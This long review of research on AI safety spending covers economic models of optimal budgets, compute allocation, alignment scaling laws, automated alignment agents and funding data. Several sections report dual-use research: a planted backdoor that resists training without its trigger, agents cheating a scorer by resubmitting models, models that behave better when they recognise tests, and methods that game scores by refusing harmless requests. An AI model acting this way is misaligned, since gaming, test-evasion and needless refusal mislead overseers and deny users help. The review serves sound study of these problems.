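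Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million to hackers, and a fixed amount of security spending halves whatever loss remains. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

| Cost of each halving | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.8 million | 28% |
| $3 million | $3.6 million | 36% |
| $6 million | $1.2 million | 12% |
| $7 million | $0 | 0% |

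As protection gets more expensive, the share rises at first, peaks at 37%, and then falls to zero. The same 37% limit applies to any curve where no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before it.

The 37% limit fails for problems with a threshold. If a $9 million system would prevent the whole $10 million loss and anything cheaper would be useless, the company should spend 90% of the expected loss. The limit can also fail when returns follow an S-shaped curve, where early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. If AI safety research produces nothing useful until it solves some central problem, the 37% limit gives no reason to cap its budget.

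Jones's curve has no threshold, so his optimum should fall within the limit, but it is far above it. The removable risk is worth 0.6 years of consumption, so the limit is about 0.22 years, or 2.2% of consumption a year for a decade. His optimum of 15.8% a year adds up to almost 1.6 years over the same period. The typical person would be paying more than twice the value of eliminating all the removable risk.

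### Counting the cost of every year

The cause seems to be a mismatch in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper, where he compares the effect of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

The error is easiest to see in dollars. One percent of average consumption is $560 a year, or $5,600 over the decade. The first 1% lowers each person's risk of death by 0.033 percentage points. If a life is worth $6.8 million, that reduction is worth about $2,300, less than half its ten-year cost. The sixteenth 1% is worth only about $800. The model values each dollar more highly when people have fewer left to spend, so by then giving up $560 in a single year also costs roughly $800. This is why the calculation stops near 16%.

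If the cost of all ten years counts, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. It is also zero in every variation in which Jones changes one input, with one exception. When he adds the welfare of a future generation, the best amount is a few percent of GDP. Most of his simulations would also give zero.

The case for large budgets then depends on the risk being higher than Jones assumed. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero if the initial risk is below about 2.4%, 8.3% of GDP a year if it is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones's headline figure is about right for a risk ten times as high as the one he assumed. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts those estimates, and Jones's view of how much spending reduces risk,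 should still want to spend a great deal.

### The curve nobody has measured

Jones has no data showing that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He acknowledges that the optimum depends on how effective spending is, and he varies that effectiveness over almost its full range. But he keeps the exponential shape throughout, which matters even more for a government deciding whether to spend another $100 million.

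On Jones's exponential curve, the first $100 million lowers the risk by about 0.000001 percentage points. Suppose instead that spending starts to matter at $100 million and that each doubling after that lowers the risk by the same amount, as under the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt proposed for research. Spending would have to double about 18 times to reach American GDP, which is around $30 trillion. If those doublings together also remove half of the removable risk, each one lowers the risk by about 0.014 percentage points.

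The two curves give the same estimate of what spending a year's GDP would achieve, but their estimates of the benefit from doubling a $100 million budget differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The extra $100 million isn't worth spending if the exponential curve is right, but it would be one of the best investments a government ever made if the logarithmic curve is. An estimate of what trillions of dollars could do is therefore almost no help in deciding how to spend the first few billion.

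The exponential curve also has no limit on how fast a country can spend. At 15.8% of GDP, the United States would spend more than $4 trillion a year on AI safety, far more than a field with few trained researchers could absorb. In the model, the sixteenth percent of GDP still buys a third as much risk reduction as the first, which is hard to believe for money spent that quickly.

### Paying for safety or giving up the technology

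Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much extinction risk humanity should accept in exchange for the faster economic growth that AI could bring. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares several futures. In the best, an AI with the right goals makes everyone rich. In others, an AI takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or years later.

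Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a lot to reduce even a low risk of extinction from AI. If no amount of money can bring the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about giving up AI depends on how much extra wealth can improve life. Suppose life at today's living standards is worth 100 units, and wealth could raise that to at most 150. Even if AI made people as rich as possible, the planner should accept at most a one in three chance of extinction, because a two in three chance of 150 is worth 100. If wealth could make life worth 10,000 units, the planner should accept up to a 99% chance of extinction. Economists call satisfaction "bounded" when it has a ceiling, as in the first case. Growiec and Prettner consider bounded satisfaction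 more realistic, and their result fails only if satisfaction is unbounded.

Even a planner whose satisfaction can grow without limit would spend a lot on safety, because the better the future could be, the more there is to lose. This suggests that people who disagree about whether to build powerful AI could still agree to spend money on making it safer.

But a high willingness to pay for a lower risk doesn't show that more spending would lower it. Governments would pay enormous sums for an HIV vaccine, for example, but nobody has one to sell. To conclude that we are spending too little, Growiec and Prettner need to show that the next dollar of safety research would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. Estimates of how bad extinction would be can't establish that marginal return.

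### Dividing computing power

Computing power may limit an AI company more than money does. The company must divide its chips among serving customers, building more capable models and making models safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice in two preprints dated November 2026.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company from the point when AI has fully automated software engineering. At full speed, the company then takes 18 months to build an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In the model, humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way.

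The model tracks the hazard, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. It has two sources. Running a dangerous model creates risk every month, while training a more capable one creates risk with every advance, however long the advance takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

hazard = (risk from the current model + risk from advancing) × e^(−*S*)

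*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time it grows by 0.69, all later hazard halves. Compute adds to the stock with diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by watching the models it already sells. Doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Giving all compute to safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning 2.7 times as fast.

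Gan first considers a case where the extra compute for safety comes from customer services, so capability research continues at its normal speed. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. This frees enough compute to raise the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the company instead uses much more of the extra compute early, starting with over a third of its chips on safety, the chance falls to 51%.

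Larger sacrifices by customers buy less and less:

| Customer services given up | Risk if only customers pay | Fall per 1% of services | Risk if capability research can also slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 2.1 points | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 0.65 points | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 0.17 points | 21.1% |

By the last row, taking some compute from capability research as well clearly helps. Customers have so little compute left that each further chip is very valuable to them. Slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous advance. The drawbacks are that people live with already risky models for longer and customers wait longer for better ones.

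The cost of that wait depends on what happens to the research chips once the work is finished. The last column assumes they can start serving customers immediately, so finishing late is expensive. If the chips are no use to customers, delay costs much less, and the company should slow capability research a little even with the smallest budget. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of the compute to begin with, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay.

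In this model, slowing down helps only because researchers use the time to learn. If safety research taught them nothing, moving compute from capability research to safety research would increase the danger, because the same risky models would be around for longer.

Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the compute shares before knowing how productive safety research is. With the smallest budget, this uncertainty adds less than 0.15 percentage points of risk, because the best shares within that budget hardly change. The overlap between safety and capability research, which also makes budgets hard to count, can matter more. If safety work turns out to make models more capable as well, and freed chips can serve customers, the fixed shares can be up to 5.9 points worse than the best choice.

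### A risk limit and a deadline

Regulators might instead want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a limit and that development won't slow so much that a foreign rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when they can keep both promises.

The limit is a hazard of about 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final and most capable model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Safety researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which includes the 18 it needs at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

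Whether there is enough time depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, a government would have to accept more risk or more delay than its targets allow, however it divided the compute. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the same work would take more than 34 months.

The 17.2 months is a minimum because it leaves no compute for building the model. Gan therefore describes a feasible plan in which the company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of the chips can do the capability work that half would have done a year earlier, and the rest can continue safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of their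 services over five years.

The plan relies on compute growing regardless of how the company uses it. But this version of the plan requires the company to stop serving customers for two and a half years, and the company would then lose the revenue that pays for new chips. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out how companies and rivals would respond.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main risk figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. The organisation, which forecasts AI progress, describes four options:

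- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research
- a limit on the risk each company creates, such as 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors

To explain the last option, the AI Futures Project supposes that assessors expect 18 months of full-speed development with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the limit could cut that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which it thinks would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Its figures for takeoff speed and risk are "for the sake of example", and it says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control.

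Gan uses these figures to calculate safety productivity. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the 18 months, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. Gan treats the risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. For the chance of catastrophe to fall to 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of research then cuts the hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, and the pause itself adds 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% chance.

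So the model assumes, rather than shows, that safety research works well. It starts from an example in which a year of research removes almost two thirds of the danger, and calculates what different amounts of compute would do if that were true. The example may also overstate the effect of research, because the AI Futures Project expected its risk limit to work partly by making companies withdraw misbehaving models, choose safer designs and monitor their systems better. If a year of research alone would have reduced the risk only to about 57%, safety research would be about half as productive as Gan assumes.

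The starting risk matters much less to the comparison between plans. When Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the same extra safety compute lowers that chance to 14%. When the starting chance is 10%, it falls to about 5%. The extra compute removes roughly half of the total hazard in each case, but this consistency isn't independent support for the result, because Gan scales the assumed effect of the pause in proportion to the starting risk.

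Gan says in both papers that Anthropic's AI, Claude, derived and checked the algebra, wrote the code for the calibration and simulations, and edited the drafts. Gan directed this work, checked all the output, and takes responsibility for it. Readers can reproduce the simplest results, such as the 5.8 halvings, with a calculator. The fall from 75% to 51% comes from a computer search through possible plans, so its reliability depends on both the code and the example the search started from.

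The AI Futures Project and Gan's model also differ on timing. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when AI is more dangerous and capable enough to help with safety research. In Gan's model, the company should do most of its extra safety research early, because what it learns reduces all the later danger and customers lose less while their service is still poor. This result assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. If productivity rose more than about threefold as AI improved, waiting could be better.

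Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Researchers can measure how often existing models fail and whether extra safety work makes them fail less, but converting such a result into Gan's units would require a further assumption about how failures in today's models relate to a future loss of control.

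## Measurements on AI models: does more safety effort lower failure rates?

Gan had to assume how much risk a month of safety research removes, but failures in existing models are easier to study. A researcher can ask a model 1,000 questions, count the false answers, train the model on some corrections and count again. The researcher then knows how much effort the training took and how much the failure rate changed, which is most of what we need to calculate a return.

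Safety effort clearly lowers the failure rates that researchers measure. A few hundred training examples can remove most of some kinds of bad behaviour from a model. It is less clear how the cost changes as models grow, or whether those failures are the ones that matter.

### The cost of a fixed level of safety

Earlier research on model size points in different directions. Larger models were more likely to agree with whatever the user believed, and easier to corrupt with bad training data. But some models became harder to trick into harmful answers as they grew. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, argues that these results don't conflict, because each describes a different failure. Canale, an independent researcher, proposes measuring each failure separately with this equation:

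effort needed = *a* × *N*^α

*N* is the size of the model, usually its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Effort is the training data or compute that a given method needs to reduce the failure rate to a fixed target. The exponent α works like an elasticity, so a model 1% larger needs about α% more effort.

With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times larger needs about four times the safety effort (10^0.60). If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, the share spent on safety falls to about 40% of what it was.

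| Exponent | Effort for a model ten times larger | Safety's share of a budget ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.9 times | 9% of the old share |
| 0.48 | 3 times | 30% of the old share |
| 0.60 | 4 times | 40% of the old share |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times the old share |

Below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget, but above 1 its share grows until the developer has to accept more failures, stop building larger models or find a better method.

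The dividing line is at 1 only if the budget grows in proportion to model size. Developers often increase training text along with parameters, and compute then grows with roughly the square of model size. The dividing line would be 2 if the budget grew that fast.

The exponent compares how much effort different models need to reach the same failure rate, so it also doesn't measure the marginal return, which is how much the next hour of training would improve any one model.

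### Defending text classifiers

Canale's first estimate uses data that Howe and colleagues published on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They trained the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and used an automated attack to alter messages so that the models would misclassify them. They then added altered messages with the correct labels to the training data, a method called adversarial training.

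Canale registered an analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with the model losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary messages. All 16 training runs on the spam task reached it. The estimated exponent was 0.60 on the spam task (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) and 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49 on three other tasks.

The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the fitted curve implies that it needed about 33 times as much compute for its defence. As a share of the compute originally used to build the model, the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest.

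The true exponent could be higher. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the small models' compute. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, and their exponent was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher.

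The test also used an equally strong attacker against every model, but real attackers can buy more compute too. According to Canale's summary of Howe and colleagues' work, scaling up attacks outpaces adversarial training. A defender may then have to spend more each year just to keep the failure rate the same.

Some of the training didn't work at any amount tested. None of the models trained against a weaker kind of attack met the target against the stronger one. Even in the best results, attacks succeeded 15 to 35% of the time. This is an example of a floor on risk, and lowering it required a different training method.

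### Correcting language models

Canale then trained Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model received a small trainable add-on while its original parameters stayed fixed. Canale counted the training examples needed to reach a target failure rate and still meet it at the next check. Each example costs more compute in a larger model, and the exponents below take this into account:

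| Failure | Rate before correction, from smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% falling to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37–48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 61% rising to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than usual to allow for testing several failures at once. One disposition question asks whether the model would like to run its own small country, and a yes counts as risky. In the sycophancy test, an imaginary user states an opinion before asking for the model's view. The answers would match the user's opinion about half the time by chance, so the target is 55% rather than zero.

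A model ten times larger needs slightly less compute to correct its false answers, but the largest models were already close to the target. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. Much of the apparent reduction in compute therefore came from larger models giving fewer false answers before any correction.

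The result for stated dispositions is more convincing because all the models started from similar rates, but the effort needed for this correction rises faster with size among the larger models. At 72 billion parameters, Canale estimates a local exponent of about 1, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. A repeat on the newer Qwen3 family, with models up to 14 billion parameters, gave 0.30 overall but 0.85 without the smallest model. The effort seems to grow more slowly than model size among small models, but may grow in proportion to size among large ones.

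For sycophancy, the data are too uncertain to tell whether the number of training examples needed to correct it grows more slowly than model size. The first run on the largest model needed more than 2,000 examples, which suggested that the number was rising sharply. Canale then repeated the run twice, and neither repeat needed more than 256. With all three runs included, the estimated exponent relating examples needed to model size is 0.83. The largest model agreed with the user 96% of the time before training, so a failure can become more common as models grow and still take few examples to correct.

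### A failure nobody knows how to trigger

Canale also planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the models give a fixed hostile reply.

Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour from every model with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, four of the five models still showed the behaviour after 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would therefore do better to spend money looking for it than to keep training.

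The experiment probably exaggerates how hard natural failures are to remove, because Canale put the backdoor in a separate add-on that the safety training could counteract but not change. Canale also ran each test only once per model. Still, the experiment shows how spending can greatly reduce a known failure but do almost nothing about an unknown one in the same model.

### The most expensive failure comes to dominate

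Developers have to control many failures at once. If the costs add up, the one with the highest exponent eventually determines the total, even if it starts out cheap. Suppose a developer with a budget of 1,000 units spends 90 on correcting false answers and 10 on deception, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2:

| Size of model and budget | Cost for false answers | Cost for deception | Share of budget |
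|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 times | 285 | 158 | 4.4% |
| 100 times | 900 | 2,512 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 times | 2,846 | 39,811 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 times | 9,000 | 630,957 | 6.4% |

A researcher who tested only the first three sizes would conclude that safety was becoming relatively cheaper. Canale proves that whenever costs are a sum of such curves with different exponents, a single curve fitted to small models underestimates the costs of larger ones.

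Real costs may not simply add together, because training against one kind of failure can also reduce another. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions reduced false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy barely changed either.

Canale's whole project cost about $360 in computing, so other researchers could easily check it. It covers a few failures in small open models, mostly using two-choice questions, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems. The measured effort excludes finding failures and testing the corrected models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, testing alone took 45 to 71% of the computing time.

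### Safety researchers at $4 an hour

A larger budget is of limited use if too few people are available to do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of that research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The work comes partly from Anthropic, whose Claude models served as the agents. The code is public.

The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, privacy violations and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

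The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time and training raised that to 80%, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was zero if the score on any one test did not improve. This kept the agents from neglecting a difficult test.

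The agents found methods that worked for each of the ten failures. The best method for deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement, while the best for sycophancy achieved about 26%. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in longer conversations with an AI auditor that made up new situations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

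For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that agents could search for promising methods while people choose the tests and refine the results. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their scores.

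Agents still cost much less than human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130. The human proposals cost up to $1,200 each, or about $5,000 for each failure. With $1 million, a funder could pay for about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of agent work.

But the $4 an hour leaves out the chips that train and test the models, which can be the larger expense. Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each experiment lasted a week and used 12 agents with eight high-end chips apiece, or about 16,000 chip-hours. At $4 an hour, the agents would cost about $8,000 per experiment. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the chips would cost about $40,000 more.

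If funders can buy safety work as compute, how much funding the field can absorb depends less on how many researchers it can train. A funder could double the effort within weeks, at least on problems where a computer can score the result. Safety work would then compete more directly with capability research and customers for the same chips, as in Gan's models.

An early test suggests that agents can also improve much more advanced models. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples, while published training methods for other models have used 300,000 or more.

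The comparison makes the cheap method look better than it is, because the agent was trying to improve the same ten kinds of behaviour that the audit measured, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover many others. The unfinished model had also already received some safety training.

### When more attempts stop helping

Chen and colleagues' results also give some evidence about diminishing returns. For two of the failures, they ranked the successful methods by their scores on the original tests, then had the AI auditor examine models trained with four of them. The auditor rated each model's behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst:

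| Training method | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods achieved nearly all the improvement. The best methods scored higher on the original tests, but the auditor found little or no further benefit from them. For deception, the worst method left behaviour slightly worse than no training.

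Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they examined only four methods for each failure. The tests may have stopped capturing real improvements, or such small models may have had little room left to improve. Returns could also be logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of research. A funder could solve the first problem by paying for better tests, but paying for more attempts would help only if returns are logarithmic.

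The choice of method mattered more than the number of attempts. In another experiment on sycophancy, the agents could use any data but only a basic training technique. They proposed more methods than any other team in the comparison, yet achieved at most 4.5% of the possible improvement. Allowing one additional technique raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions to 26.4%. Each version ran only once, but the gaps are large. The pattern resembles Canale's result with the weaker attack, where more training of the wrong kind never reached the target.

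The agents also benefited from quick feedback. Five agents can test 150 methods in two days if each trial takes about an hour and a half. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for five days, the same 150 trials would take five agents five months. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

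### Why a lower failure rate may not mean lower risk

A model can improve on a test without becoming safer in other situations. Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single test of whether models obey hidden instructions. The team's best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but on two other tests of the same failure it achieved 2% and −12%, the latter meaning that the result got worse. A company that judged its safety spending by the first test alone would have overestimated the return.

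Safety training can also lower a failure rate by making a model less useful. In another experiment, some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The researchers rejected these, but methods that reduced usefulness by less could still win. The winning methods in the ten main experiments all made models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The samples were too small to rule out chance for any single drop, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be a coincidence.

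The measured failure rate leaves out failures that nobody finds. Suppose a model has 100 distinct faults, and its developer finds and fixes 90. The developer's tests now show no failures. If an outside auditor finds half of the remaining ten, the developer will appear to have fixed 90 out of 95 faults, or about 95%, when the true figure is 90%. Better audits bring the estimate closer to the true figure, so spending on them can raise the measured failure rate while reducing the actual risk.

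Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate is 5%. If further training only teaches it to recognise 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1% but users are no safer. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting methods that made the models more aware of being tested.

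Some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many standard safety tests correlate highly with general ability and with the compute used in training. In Canale's figures, the rate of false answers before any correction was 53% for the smallest model and 12% for the largest. A developer that released those models in order of size could credit its safety budget with an improvement that came from building larger models. Health researchers face a similar problem when incomes and health budgets rise together.

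Researchers have since tried to separate safety from ability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests what a model believes and then whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. Chen and colleagues used MASK to measure deception, so that their agents could not score well just by teaching a model more facts, and compared each model with its own untrained version, which removes the effect of size differences.

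We can't predict how much harm to expect from a failure rate alone, even an accurate one. If a developer halves the rate but three times as many people use the model, the number of failures rises by half. Persistent attackers are also more likely to succeed than the rate per attempt suggests. If each attempt to get around a safeguard independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per attempt lowers that to 39%, but someone who tries 1,000 times still has a chance of more than 99%.

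The research can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods that the researchers reported came from detected cheating. But the system that confirmed the cheating ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it could have the same blind spots.

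*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger remains even if the agents are honest. Many important safety questions have no reliable test, so people must judge whether an argument or experiment is convincing. Agents could produce work that looks sound but contains errors that neither they nor their human supervisors catch. The resulting false confidence could lead a developer to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. Buying thousands of hours of cheap research on such questions could therefore increase the risk unless the developer can also pay for enough competent checking.

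## AI safety budgets and the judgement of those who fund and do the work

Experiments on failure rates can show how much it costs to fix a known fault in a particular model. But someone with $100 million to give to AI safety needs to know how much the risk of serious harm would fall if the whole field had that much more to spend. Nobody has measured this, so funders and researchers rely on their own judgement and incomplete data on budgets, papers and staff.

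### What governments, donors and companies spend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before companies release them. The science department, DSIT (2025), gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four years to "maintain current operations". In the same document, the department estimates that each pound of public research spending produces an average of £8 of net benefits in the long run, across all kinds of research. It gives no such estimate for AISI.

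A year later the government added £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the spending, but if spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's budget by two thirds.

techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for "AI security" in the same package. AISI gets 29% of that. The rest pays for work against biological threats, AI tools for cyber defence, and a centre that looks for weaknesses in important computer systems. This may prevent a lot of harm, but little of it pays for making AI systems themselves safer.

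The largest donor to AI safety is probably Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies donors gave $450–750 million to AI safety and security that year. If the figures cover similar work, Good Ventures planned to give more in 2026 than all donors gave in 2024.

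The chip maker NVIDIA has promised to donate computing time to British researchers for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It values the donation at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years. Part of the computing time goes to university groups that also develop new kinds of AI, so some of it may support capability research.

Of those who fund AI safety work, companies disclose the least about their spending on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, but its breakdown doesn't list safety separately. Anthropic began to fill this gap in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated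 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute between July 13 and 20.

If that share had held throughout 2025, Anthropic's safety compute would have cost about $250 million, roughly three times AISI's budget. The true figure could be very different, because one week may not be typical and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

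| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | AISI's testing and research |
| Good Ventures | About $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI grants, including policy and training |
| NVIDIA | $50 million a year | Compute for British researchers, at NVIDIA's valuation |
| Anthropic | 6% of research compute in one week | Work the company classes as safety |

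Adding these up would mix different periods and definitions, and the total would still omit most companies.

### Counting papers

Two counts in 2026 tried to measure safety research by publications. One used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety, not counting work on fairness or ordinary reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

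Donors can't take credit for most of the growth in safety papers. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers available in full in 2026. Dividing donors' spending by the number of safety papers would therefore credit them with a lot of work they didn't pay for.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using only their titles. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

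A company can produce more safety work even as safety's share of its posts falls. If it goes from 10 safety posts out of 15 to 20 out of 40, its safety output doubles while the share drops from 67% to 50%. Anthropic's capability teams may simply have become more vocal, according to the company count. The method also counts a short post and a year-long study equally, and it leaves out unpublished research.

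### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" over the next four years, Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power that the company had promised it over four years, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune. It got far less, from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, Quartz reports, and the company had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned.

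That August, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. That version is much easier to meet, because it could include routine product testing. In 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that, according to Tech Brew, drew on hundreds of pages of undisclosed internal documents. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a daily.dev summary of the investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2% of compute.

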